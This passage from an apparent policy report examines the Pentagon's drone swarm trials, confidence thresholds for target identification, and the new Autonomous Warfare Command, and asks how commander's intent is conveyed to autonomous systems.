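DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* describes the later call for proposals, which invited companies to a trial in June. Each swarm needed at least four aircraft flying at once. The aim was to have tested packages of aircraft, software and tactics ready for military units within 90 days. The swarms should need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command". These demands are compatible if the commander's guidance before launch is good enough, so the project depends on intent more than its documents indicate.

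According to the call for proposals, the United States lacks doctrine for large groups of cheap robots, but DefenseScoop found that the call didn't explicitly address how to fill that gap. Doctrine is one of the main sources of implicit intent. Without it, a company's engineers have to decide what a swarm should do in situations its orders don't cover, and the officer who launches the swarm may not know what they decided.

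The department also wants swarms that can adjust their confidence thresholds during a mission. If the software lowers the threshold for identifying a tank from 90 to 70 percent, and its percentages are accurate, it will accept objects with up to a 30 percent chance of being something else. Under Directive 3000.09, risk to non-targets is a matter of the commander's intent, so a commander would reasonably expect to set the threshold, or at least a minimum for it.

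### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an interim team, Project Agincourt, will prepare for the command and that the department is also introducing career paths for specialists in autonomy. The command needs legislation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the target date for an initial capability is October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo.

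The command could ease the sponsorship problem, since the same organization would buy the vehicles and work with the people who use them. It could also add to the turnover in program owners. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. By November, one of the leaders of Project Agincourt was speaking for the orchestrator program, which had begun under three other organizations. Changing formats hurt BML, and a requirement to carry a purpose could just as easily get lost when a program changes owners.

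The memo's mission statement covers building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, but doesn't mention how people should give them orders. The new career paths may matter more for intent, because specialists who work with the same vehicles for years could learn which instructions the software executes literally and write their orders accordingly. But Shattuck's results suggest that experience alone may not be enough, so the specialists would also need regular exercises in which the plan fails.
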